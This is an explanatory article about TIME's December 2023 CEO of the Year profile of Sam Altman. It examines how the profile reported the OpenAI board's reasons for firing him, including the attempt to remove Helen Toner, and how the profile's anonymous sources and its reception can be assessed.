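# TIME's 2023 CEO of the Year Profile of Sam Altman and Its Reporting on His Firing

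## The firing, the award and how the profile was made

"CEO of the Year 2023: Sam Altman" is a magazine profile of the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Naina Bajekal and Billy Perrigo (2023) wrote it for TIME, which published it online on 6 December 2023 to accompany its CEO of the Year award. OpenAI's board had fired Altman nineteen days earlier, and he had won his job back within five days. In the profile, people who know Altman call him brilliant and uncommonly driven. Some of them, mostly unnamed, also accuse him of misleading colleagues and directors and of seeking power.

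Those accusations are why the profile is still of interest. The directors had told the public almost nothing about why they fired Altman, but Bajekal and Perrigo had spoken to people who knew what the directors had discussed. Sworn testimony from May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, now makes it possible to check parts of the profile.

### A board that could fire the chief executive

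OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, and ensure that everyone benefited from it. Donors pledged $1 billion, but Bajekal and Perrigo recount that OpenAI had collected only $130 million by 2019. Its researchers wanted more computing power than donations would cover.

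So the nonprofit set up a company beneath itself, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes and earn returns up to a fixed multiple, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's duty to its charter came before their money, and these papers opened with large purple warning boxes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A later operating agreement, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, also puts the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

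Altman cited this arrangement when people asked why they should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, according to the fuller version of his answer in Fast Company Middle East. He added that he had no super-voting shares, which carry extra votes and let some founders keep control of their companies. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." He also owned no equity in OpenAI. According to Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, he chose this to keep a majority of the board independent of the company.

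On paper this was a strong safeguard, because a chief executive with no shares or special votes has no formal way to block his own dismissal beyond his single seat on the board. But the structure did not require employees to stay after such a dismissal, or prevent Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, from intervening. At Davos in January 2024, Altman looked back on his remark and said, "The board did that," Fortune (2024) reported.

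In November 2023 that board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the Rand Corporation; and Helen Toner, an expert in AI policy at Georgetown University.

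The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The public filings reviewed in Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* list three more outsiders: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd. All three left during the year. Hoffman announced in March that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a rival AI company, Inflection. Semafor later reported that Altman had asked him to leave and that Hoffman was privately unhappy about it. The remaining directors argued over replacements, according to three people who spoke to Bajekal and Perrigo, and the seats stayed empty.

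These departures mattered in November because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague from the board. That took five votes when the board had nine members, but only four when it had six. Because all three who left were outsiders, the three remaining independent directors needed a fourth vote from an insider, which Sutskever supplied.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and would announce it soon.

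OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the firing in its announcement. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. This charge is broader than lying, because a chief executive can fail to tell a board what it needs to know without stating a falsehood. The directors gave no example. As rumours spread, they said they had no dispute with Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, the selling of its technology or the pace of its research. They objected to his behaviour towards the board and his lack of transparency with it, which they said had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

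In the same announcement, the board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him in his job. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that he resigned within hours.

The board contacted Altman the next morning. He says it asked him to come back, while people close to the board told Bajekal and Perrigo that the directors wanted to discuss how to stabilize the company before it fell apart. Talks lasted nearly 48 hours, with Murati and the other executives arguing for his return. On the night of Sunday 19 November, the board instead replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would start a new AI unit there, and Microsoft signaled that it would welcome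 anyone else from OpenAI.

By the end of Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. At least 725 had signed by the following day, about 94 per cent of the staff, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The signatories called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and accused them of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever also signed, having posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. People dispute what so many signatures prove, since employees also stood to lose a lucrative share sale.

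Bajekal and Perrigo write that within hours of the firing, staff threatened to leave. If so, the letter came later, because its signatories complain that Murati was replaced, which happened on Sunday night.

The two sides settled overnight from 21 to 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, replacing Shear, who had held the job for about 72 hours. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat on the board. A new board would supervise an investigation into Altman's conduct and the decision to fire him. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo stayed. He was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) reported that the three would choose further members, up to a total of nine.

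Bajekal and Perrigo write that Altman's return seemed to show that the accountability he had advertised in June was "a mirage". The terms of the deal support a somewhat milder reading. The directors did use their power to fire him, and before most of them left they secured an investigation and kept him off the board. But they could not uphold the dismissal when the staff, the executives and the company's main backer all opposed it.

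OpenAI has since replaced the structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation since October 2025. This kind of company has a legal duty to advance a stated mission, and investors hold ordinary shares in OpenAI's. Altman and D'Angelo both sit on the Foundation's board.

### The award

TIME announced Altman's title two weeks after his return, on the same day that it named the singer Taylor Swift Person of the Year. In its press release, TIME (2023) explained at length why it had chosen Swift. Further down, it listed Altman as CEO of the Year, the footballer Lionel Messi as Athlete of the Year and the performer Alex Newell as Breakthrough of the Year, each with a link but no reasons. It listed Altman's title separately from two others that came from "branded content partnerships" with sponsors.

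Altman was also among the nine finalists for TIME's 2023 Person of the Year, according to the Associated Press' *Taylor Swift is named Time Magazine's person of the year* (2023). *Time reveals shortlist for 2023 Person of the Year* (Raiken, 2023) covered the contenders on 4 December. *Taylor Swift may be Person of the Year* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), an edition of Fortune's daily newsletter, said TIME's editors had "punted" by giving Swift the top title and creating a new one for Altman, in what it said history would remember as the year of AI.

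The name "CEO of the Year" was new in 2023, but TIME had given a similar award before. Fox Business' *Who is Eric Yuan?* (2020) noted that TIME had named Yuan, the head of the video-call company Zoom, its "businessperson of the year" in 2020. TIME kept the newer name in the following years. TIME (2024) gave the title to Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, in a profile that Perrigo wrote, and TIME (2025) gave it to Neal Mohan of YouTube.

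TIME published only brief reasons for choosing Altman. In *Behind the Scenes of TIME’s 2023 Person of the Year Issue*, editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs (2023) quoted a colleague who called Altman, Messi and Swift "three of the most captivating people in the world", but the essay he wrote to explain the year's choice discusses only Swift. On the radio that morning, in WNYC's *Taylor Swift's Influence* (2023), a caller complained that TIME was amplifying a celebrity while neglecting women who work on AI ethics, and Jacobs answered that the issue also recognised Altman "for his contributions to AI and the story that he told". Introducing a podcast about the profile, TIME (2023) cited the release of ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, and described Altman as the public face of the technology.

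On the page for its announcement video, TIME applied its traditional Person of the Year test to Swift, Messi and Altman together, describing them as the people who had most shaped the year's headlines, "for better or for worse". That test measures influence, which Altman plainly had, since his dismissal nearly emptied his company. The editors could therefore honour him while also reporting serious accusations against him. But "contributions to AI" sounds more like praise, as does the TIME event held in New York on 12 December to celebrate "leadership and impact", where Jacobs interviewed Altman on stage. Readers therefore had some grounds for taking the award as an endorsement. Asked at the event who else might have deserved the title, Altman said, in the recording that TIME (2023) released, that he would give it to one of the other AI companies.

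### The reporting

Bajekal was an executive editor at TIME and Perrigo a technology correspondent. According to the magazine, they had been talking to Altman and people around him for months. Altman gave them three interviews in November, some before the firing and some after. On 6 November they were backstage at OpenAI's first developer conference in San Francisco, where he was rehearsing with a speech coach before speaking to about 900 people. They interviewed him on 8 November, and Joe Pugliese took his portrait for the magazine the same day. The last interview was on 30 November, exactly a year after ChatGPT's release, following Altman's second official day back in charge.

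Altman gave the early interview nine days before he lost his job. He was calm and expansive, and he thought the chance of AI wiping out humanity had fallen over the past year. When he commented on the firing, he had just been reinstated, and an investigation into his conduct was still ahead.

Bajekal and Perrigo also interviewed more than 20 people in Altman's circle, including current and former employees, several senior executives and others who had worked closely with him. The group included both admirers and critics, but for what happened inside the board, the reporters usually relied on only two or three people at a time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not disclose details until the independent review was complete, and that it continued to stand behind Altman.

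Nobody has said publicly when TIME chose Altman as CEO of the Year. Jacobs wrote that the magazine's editors and reporters first debated Person of the Year in September, and that teams then began covering the most promising candidates. The portrait session shows that TIME was seriously interested in Altman before the firing, but he was also a contender for Person of the Year, and the same photographs and interviews would have worked for that profile too. The editors may have picked him as CEO of the Year early in the autumn and kept him through the upheaval, or they may have decided only after he got his job back.

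## What the profile reported about the board's concerns

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example. Anonymous sources who knew what the directors had discussed gave Bajekal and Perrigo an example and made several broader accusations about how Altman dealt with colleagues.

### The broader accusations

Four people who had worked with Altman said he could be slippery, and at times misleading and deceptive. This accusation has more sources than any other in the profile, but it is also the vaguest, because Bajekal and Perrigo cite no incident to support it.

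Two people familiar with the board's proceedings called Altman skilled at manipulating people. They said he had repeatedly received feedback that he was sometimes dishonest in making people feel he agreed with them when he did not. If so, he almost certainly knew the effect he was having. They saw this habit as part of a broader attempt to consolidate power. Yet one of them also described Altman as "a really nice guy" who cared about the mission and about humanity, and said the story would be easier to tell if Altman were a terrible person. That makes this source harder to dismiss as an enemy, although both people were inferring Altman's aims from his behaviour.

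Two people familiar with the board's discussions said Altman played people off against one another to get the result he wanted, and tried to make sure that information flowed through him. One said he kept "the picture somewhat fragmented", which made it hard for directors to know where others stood. The same person accepted that some of this is normal in business, but said Altman had crossed certain thresholds that made it increasingly difficult to hold him accountable. Bajekal and Perrigo do not say what the thresholds were.

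OpenAI's independent directors had a stronger reason to object to such a chief executive than the board of an ordinary company, which might put up with him as long as he delivered results. They had jobs elsewhere and took no part in running the company, so they had few ways to check what Altman told them. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations stressed that the directors were also supervising people who believed they were building the most important technology in history. On this view, the directors did not need to catch Altman in a grave offence before acting, because they could not do their job once they could no longer rely on his word, and it would have been reckless to wait for a disaster.

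According to Bajekal and Perrigo, the three independent directors and Sutskever reached this view "little by little, at different rates". The only specific incident the profile describes came late in that process.

### The attempt to remove Helen Toner

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Toner and several co-authors. *Decoding Intentions* proposes that governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable through costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will be harmed if they fail to follow through. For example, a company that publicly commits to testing its models damages its reputation if it then skips the tests. Only one of the paper's three case studies deals with companies that release large language models,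 the technology behind ChatGPT. The other two concern governments.

The paper, which an OpenAI director had co-written, praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, for holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. It said the delay showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". This criticism of OpenAI's most successful product was quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

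Altman complained to Toner and then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. Metz, Mickle and Isaac, who reported on the dispute for the New York Times on 21 November, saw the email. In it, Altman called the paper dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The worry had some basis, since a regulator might take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble inside the company. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of a longer New York Times article from 9 December, reports that Toner answered that the paper was merely academic but offered to write the board an apology, and that Altman accepted.

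Altman nevertheless tried to push Toner off the board. Two people familiar with the discussions told Bajekal and Perrigo that he had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately. The profile names neither director, but two days later Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) identified the second as McCauley. One of Bloomberg's sources said Altman had told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." People with knowledge of the conversations told the New York Times that when colleagues asked McCauley about the claim, she called it "absolutely false". OpenAI said Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

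A chief executive is entitled to argue that a director should leave, but the sources objected that Altman had invented support for the idea. Directors are more likely to agree if they believe a colleague has already made up her mind, and they discover the deception only if they talk to each other.

The sources told Bajekal and Perrigo that this episode was representative of how Altman undermined good governance, and one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not trust him. They said it did not prompt the decision to fire him. Other reporting partly supports their account. One person told Bloomberg that board members had begun talking about removing Altman earlier in the autumn. During the talks about his return, Altman reportedly offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views, but the board feared that an apology for one incident would make it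 look like the only reason for the firing.

However, the distinction also suited the directors, because many people suspected a personal vendetta. Toner had cast one of the four votes against Altman, who had tried to remove her, and the vote came only a few weeks after her paper. Even if the directors had doubted Altman for months, as their side maintains, they might not have acted on those doubts without the Toner affair.

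### What Toner's seat was worth

Removing Toner would have taken four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had at most three between them, so they would have needed McCauley or D'Angelo. An untrue report that McCauley was in favour could have affected the outcome. If Toner had been removed, three votes would have been a majority of the remaining five directors.

| Directors voting together | With Toner (4 of 6 needed) | Without Toner (3 of 5 needed) |
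|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | 3, one short | 3, a majority |
| The independent directors | 3, one short | 2, one short |
| The independent directors and Sutskever | 4, a majority | 3, a majority |

Removing Toner would have given the three insiders a majority whenever they agreed, though Sutskever could still have joined McCauley and D'Angelo to dismiss Altman. The board also had three empty seats to fill. The directors had vetted four candidates for one of them without settling on anyone, two people told Metz and colleagues, and the deadlock had deepened the split between the other directors and Altman and Brockman. If the board had added two directors loyal to Altman and Brockman, the four of them would have held a majority of the seven votes without Sutskever.

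Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argued that this was Altman's purpose and that the paper was a pretext, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reposted. According to Branwen, Altman would have used a temporary majority to appoint one agreeable director and then others, until he controlled the board permanently. Branwen added that Altman and the other directors must have seen this, which would explain why they could not agree on new members.

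The arithmetic is correct if Sutskever sided with Altman, and Altman had some reason to expect that he would. A person involved in the conversations told Metz and colleagues that senior OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether Toner should be removed. The motive, though, is Branwen's inference. None of the people Bajekal and Perrigo quote describes a plan to fill the empty seats, although two accuse Altman of consolidating power. In his email, Altman gave a different reason, the regulator's investigation, and he may well have had both in mind.

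Sutskever's motives complicate the directors' case. Bajekal and Perrigo present him as one of four people with growing concerns about Altman's behaviour. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had also reduced his responsibilities in October, amid friction with Altman and Brockman, and that he later appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner. The New York Times reported that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, and that Sutskever then told several directors he might quit. His lawyer called the claim about quitting "categorically false". Sutskever could have been right about Altman even if he had a grievance, but he cast the decisive vote and was not a disinterested observer.

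### Complaints from senior leaders

Two people familiar with the board's thinking told Bajekal and Perrigo that senior OpenAI leaders had raised various concerns with the directors about Altman's behaviour and its effect on the company's culture. These complaints informed the decision to fire him. They also help explain why the directors made their worst miscalculation, which was to expect the executive team to accept the firing.

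The profile gives no details of the complaints. The Washington Post published some on 8 December, and Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* reproduces long extracts. A small number of senior leaders, some of whom managed large teams, had told the board that autumn that Altman was psychologically abusive and pitted employees against each other in unhealthy ways. Several employees said they feared retaliation. One told the board that Altman had become hostile after hearing critical feedback, then undermined the employee with their own team. The directors did not use the word "abuse". They reviewed Altman's conduct, weighing the devotion he inspired in parts of the company against the risk of losing leaders who found him toxic.

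In *OpenAI Leaks Confirm the Story*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that little of this was concrete. He wrote that what the Post described might be abuse or the ordinary friction of a high-pressure company. He was more struck that managers had been worried enough to go to the board at all. OpenAI replied that its senior leadership team had unanimously asked for Altman's return, which is hard to reconcile with serious complaints from the same group. Both accounts could be true if only a few managers complained, or if those who did disliked working for Altman but thought losing the company would be worse.

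### Why the directors moved fast and in secret

Once the directors had decided to fire Altman, they worried that he would notice and start rallying support or attacking their credibility. "He would bring the full force of his skills and abilities to bear," one person familiar with the board's discussions told Bajekal and Perrigo. So the directors voted in a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of 16 November, according to the reprint in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and told Altman the next day.

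The four directors' caution was reasonable because they needed all four of their votes. If Altman had won back any one director, the plan would have failed. He won back Sutskever within three days of the firing, which suggests that they had judged him correctly.

But secrecy also kept the directors from finding out how much support they had. A manager who complains about the chief executive may want the board to restrain him, and may be horrified when it fires him. The directors could have learned which managers supported firing Altman only by asking, and any executive they asked might have warned him.

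### False statements, omissions and manipulation

The clearest accusation against Altman in the profile is that he told a director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had not said that. If he did, he made a false statement to the board about its own business.

Altman's habit of feigning agreement is harder to classify. If he said he agreed when he did not, he was lying about his opinion. But he may instead have nodded, stayed vague and let people assume he agreed, which would have misled them without his saying anything false.

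Playing colleagues off against each other is manipulation, and a person can also do it with true statements by choosing what to tell each colleague. Mowshowitz saw the same ambiguity in the Toner episode. He thought Altman had clearly given directors false impressions, but that it was unclear whether he had lied or had chosen his words carefully. Mowshowitz thought the board had a duty to fire Altman if he had lied outright, and by that standard much depends on the exact wording of a few private conversations.

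The profile is weakest on what Altman withheld from the board, though a charge about candour calls for examples. Two people said that Altman kept information flowing through himself, but Bajekal and Perrigo do not name one fact that he kept from the directors. The New York Times offered a possible example three days later. Altman had met investors in the Middle East in September to discuss a project to make AI chips, and three people said the board was concerned that he was not sharing all his plans. Mowshowitz thought any reasonable chief executive would have known that the board wanted to hear about this. But he said that keeping quiet would not by default have broken the rules, provided Altman answered honestly when asked. The board needed more than honest answers, because directors cannot ask about a plan they do not know exists.

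### What was new in the profile

The directors' distrust of Altman was already known when TIME published the profile. Over the weekend of the firing, the newsletter piece *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* reported that some directors thought they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them. On 21 November, Metz and colleagues reported the quarrel over Toner's paper, the deadlock over the empty seats and Sutskever's belief that Altman was not always honest with the board. They also cited three people who said that the researchers who left to found Anthropic in 2021 had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out. Anthropic denied that this had happened.

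The New Yorker had already reported the main part of the Toner episode in an article by Charles Duhigg published around 1 December. According to The Decoder's summary, directors talked to each other and realised that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting Toner's removal. Duhigg also reported that the directors had acted quickly to take Altman by surprise. Bajekal and Perrigo therefore confirmed the profile's most damaging incident but were not the first to report it.

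Bajekal and Perrigo added the approach by senior leaders, which appears in neither the 21 November article nor Duhigg's. TIME reported the leaders' complaints in outline two days before the Post described them as previously unreported. Bajekal and Perrigo also added the repeated feedback about feigned agreement and the sources' insistence that the Toner episode had not prompted the firing.

The day after the profile came out, Toner gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she said the firing was about a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, but she declined to give specifics. A named director was now on record supporting the general account, though not any particular accusation. Bloomberg and the New York Times then named McCauley and reported the words Altman had allegedly attributed to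 her.

### How far the sources can be trusted

Bajekal and Perrigo repeatedly cite "two people" familiar with the board's "proceedings", "deliberations", "discussions" or "thinking", without making clear whether these are the same two people each time. A reader who adds up the citations could count eight or ten sources when there may have been only two or three. The four people who had worked with Altman could overlap with them too, since directors work with a chief executive.

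These sources consistently explain the directors' reasoning sympathetically and from the inside, so they are good evidence of what the directors believed. They are weaker evidence of what Altman said in private calls that none of them took part in, and weaker still of his motives.

Agreement between newspapers and magazines does not remove the problem, because the same few people may have talked to several of them. The Post also relied on "two people familiar with the board's thinking." Altman's email to his colleagues is better evidence because reporters saw it and did not have to rely on the directors' memories. It confirms that he reprimanded Toner and considered her paper a danger to the company, but it does not show what he told other directors about McCauley.

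## How Altman's side answered and how the profile was received

In December 2023, Altman's side answered the accusations with short statements from OpenAI, a post on X and remarks from friends, but gave no detailed account of its own. Altman mostly declined to discuss his dealings with the board and said he welcomed the coming investigation.

### The case for Altman

Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel and a mentor to Altman, was his bluntest defender. He told Bajekal and Perrigo that the board had fired Altman for "nitpicky, unfireable, not even close to fireable offenses", and that it was reckless to fire a founder "over emotional reasons". He did not say that Altman had been candid with the directors. Conway was one of the first people Altman called after losing his job, so he probably knew Altman's version of events much better than the directors'.

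Others in Silicon Valley thought such a successful founder was nearly irreplaceable. "You don't fire a Steve Jobs," said Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, although Bajekal and Perrigo point out that Apple once did. Conway was asking the wrong question if, as the directors' side held, they needed a chief executive whose word they could trust. But if the incidents were as minor as he believed, the directors had used a grand mission to excuse an overreaction.

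Altman himself was milder, writing on X of "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told staff the day after the firing that it "was due to a breakdown in communication", according to Bloomberg. Both descriptions spread the responsibility, since people can misunderstand each other without either being dishonest. Asked how he would prevent another breakdown, Altman said he did not want "to go into exactly what happened", but called good communication very important.

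Altman came closest to admitting fault over his attempt to remove Toner. The Decoder, summarising Duhigg's New Yorker article, reported that Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and that he regarded the discussions as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". According to this account, some directors lacked experience and found their responsibilities intimidating.

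OpenAI told Bloomberg that the McCauley story "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", but did not say what Altman remembered telling the directors. The denial is also somewhat at odds with his reported offer to apologise publicly. He may have made the offer to end the dispute without believing he had misled anyone, but someone who had only been clumsy would not normally need to apologise for misrepresentation.

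### The staff letter and the share sale

Altman's defenders could also point to the staff letter demanding his return. Fortune reported that the first name on it was Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace Altman, followed closely by Sutskever, one of the four people who had voted to fire him. When Bloomberg reported that senior executives had complained about Altman, OpenAI replied that his team's support showed he was "an effective CEO who is open to different points of view".

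The directors' side answered that the employees had money at stake. Almost every full-time employee had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, according to Bajekal and Perrigo. OpenAI had planned to hold a tender offer a week after the firing, letting employees sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Some expected to make millions by December and feared that the sale would collapse. One person familiar with the board's discussions said it was "unsurprising that employees banded together in the face of that particular threat".

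Employees' fear for their money was realistic. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, wrote that the valuation in the planned sale did not change after Altman came back. He doubted that it would have held if Altman had stayed away, although he thought $86 billion would still have been cheap if Altman had left for health reasons after an orderly handover. By that reasoning, the way Altman was fired threatened employees' money as much as losing him did.

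Still, a financial motive does not rule out loyalty. Mass resignation would have destroyed the value of the shares that employees wanted to sell, so the threat could protect that value only if the board gave in first. A person familiar with the discussions called the standoff "a gigantic game of chicken". Microsoft made the threat easier to carry out by offering to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman there.

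Some signatures were probably weaker evidence of support for Altman than others. Once most employees had signed, the rest faced being left at an empty company. Employees who distrusted Altman also had a reason to sign, because he might return and notice that their names were missing. One person told Bloomberg that employees had been wary of approaching directors for fear of repercussions if Altman found out.

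The board had not told employees what Altman was supposed to have done. Their letter therefore shows that they preferred him to a board that would not explain itself, but not what they would have thought of the accusations Bajekal and Perrigo published two weeks later.

Altman inadvertently weakened the claim that OpenAI could not do without him when he said, in his statement on returning, that the leadership team was clearly ready to run the company on its own. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had chosen to carry on. A reader of his blog objected that Altman's remark was just the sort of polite thing chief executives say to their teams, and that nobody else would be as good at raising money.

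### Who asked whom on 18 November

The two sides also disagree about whether the board contacted Altman the morning after the firing to invite him back or only to stabilise the company. In an interview with the Verge that Mowshowitz summarised, Altman said returning had not been his idea and that some directors had called to ask about it. He told Bajekal and Perrigo that he was defiant at first but soon felt "a sense of duty and obligation".

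If Altman is right, the directors lost confidence in their decision within a day and he came back at their request, whereas on the board's account they were trying to contain a crisis and had not conceded that he should return. By then, Altman had already begun calling investors and mentors to say he planned to start a new company.

The accounts may describe the same conversation. Altman's return was the most obvious way to stabilise OpenAI, so the directors could have raised it as a possibility, and he could have taken that as an invitation. Their next actions suggest that they would not take him back on just any terms. Bloomberg reported that during the negotiations they refused his demand for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. On Sunday night they hired Shear instead.

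### The board's silence

Even people who thought the directors had good reasons for firing Altman criticised them for giving no examples. Bajekal and Perrigo wrote that this ensured the directors would lose the public relations battle "in a landslide", whether or not they were right to fire him. Outsiders guessed that the board had acted out of a personal vendetta, an ideological dispute or incompetence. One investor speculated, without any basis, that a director was a Chinese spy.

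The board apparently stayed silent even with Shear, the interim chief executive it had hired, which left it little chance of persuading 770 employees. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

People with knowledge of the proceedings told Bajekal and Perrigo that legal and confidentiality reasons made it hard to share specifics. By 8 December the board was also citing the investigation. The legal worry had some basis, since Robison reported Toner's account that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic.

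Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish complaints from employees who feared retaliation, but a weaker reason not to disclose the attempt to remove Toner, which involved only Altman and the directors. The directors could have described that attempt without exposing any employees. But they worried that people would mistake one incident for the whole case, and Altman would have disputed their account.

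When Toner resigned on 29 November, she wrote that the decision to fire Altman had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and not about slowing OpenAI's work, but she still gave no example. Anonymous sources soon gave reporters several examples, but Altman was already back in charge.

### Reactions to the profile

Few published responses deal with the profile itself rather than the award or the firing. Fox Business' *Sam Altman named as Time magazine's CEO of the Year* covered only the award. It described Altman as having wrestled control of OpenAI back from "a runaway board" and quoted his hopes for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also quoted OpenAI's statement to TIME that the company would "continue to stand behind Sam", but left out the profile's accusations against him, including that he was deceptive, which came from people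 who had worked with him.

Other news organisations reported the accusations from their own sources. Bloomberg's article of 8 December reported much of the same material as the profile, but credited the New Yorker, the New York Times and the Washington Post for earlier details and did not mention TIME. The Post had also presented the senior leaders' complaints as new. TIME therefore seems to have played only a small part in spreading the accusations in the week after the profile appeared.

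Gwern Branwen, who had argued that Altman was trying to take over the board, wrote that the profile looked and began like a puff piece but contained "a fair bit of leaking I haven't seen anywhere else". He was most struck that senior leaders had taken concerns about Altman to the directors. He thought this badly weakened the claim that the board was incompetent and might also explain why the directors had trusted Murati with the interim job. It also made him more sceptical of the near-unanimous staff letter.

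Bajekal and Perrigo do not say whether Murati was among those leaders. Branwen also noticed that if the attempt to remove Toner did not prompt the firing, the profile does not explain what did. He offered his own theory about the board as an explanation.

Mowshowitz recalled in a later post, *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, that leaks from those weeks had confirmed most of his original account of the firing. He had already written in November that if a chief executive makes supervision impossible, the board has a duty to force the issue, even if nothing else is wrong. Both writers were sympathetic to the directors before 6 December, so their reactions show that the new reporting strengthened an existing view, but not whether it won over anyone who had sided with Altman.

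### Altman on stage with TIME

Six days after publishing the profile, TIME had a chance to question Altman publicly about its accusations. In the recording TIME released of their conversation in New York, Jacobs opened by asking "what the hell happened?" Altman answered that everybody involved becomes more stressed and anxious as superintelligence gets closer, and that it "all exploded".

That explanation does not depend on anyone's conduct, and it is quite different from Toner's, which was that the directors could no longer supervise the company. Altman added that the episode had been painful for him but great for OpenAI, which he said had never been more unified. A few days earlier, he had said on Trevor Noah's podcast that he was still a little in shock but had learned important lessons despite the "painful cost", as Mollman (2023) reported.

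Jacobs then asked how anyone could trust OpenAI or its leader after the company had nearly destroyed itself. Altman replied that OpenAI had always said it did not want a small group to control AGI, and conceded that "we clearly got that wrong". He added that people should not trust the company if it did not improve its governance.

Jacobs did not ask whether Altman had misled the directors, what he had told them about McCauley, or whether colleagues had warned him about feigning agreement. He moved on to Elon Musk's criticisms of OpenAI, and later to elections and Altman's favourite Taylor Swift song. TIME's write-up of the event reported that Altman "spoke candidly" about his removal and repeated his explanation about stress. It did not mention the accusations either. Altman might well have refused to answer questions about them while an investigation was pending, but the audience would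 at least have heard the questions.

### Blaming the structure

Altman's answer about governance was close to the view of critics who blamed OpenAI's structure. Divya Siddarth, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bajekal and Perrigo that "very few people are making extremely consequential decisions in a completely opaque way". Her complaint applies to the directors as well as to Altman. The reporters similarly wrote that the board, which was meant to check the chief executive's power, had itself come to seem unaccountable.

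Daniel Colson, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and founded a startup that Altman backed, believed the episode had exposed the danger of letting risk-tolerant technologists make choices that affect everyone. He said the market had created that dynamic.

This diagnosis suited Altman, because anyone who blamed the structure did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board. He told Bajekal and Perrigo, "Clearly the current thing was not good," though he had no replacement in mind. But the board could have been badly designed and still have been right about him.

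People were already debating whether Altman could be held accountable when Bajekal and Perrigo suggested that his accountability was a mirage. The philosopher Toby Ord had written, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, that the public now knew the board could not fire Altman. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, thought this went too far. He replied that the staff had refused to accept a dismissal that the board would not justify, and that nobody knew whether they would have accepted one backed by good arguments. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon said that the board has "a red button" but must explain why pressing it benefits humanity, or face a revolt.

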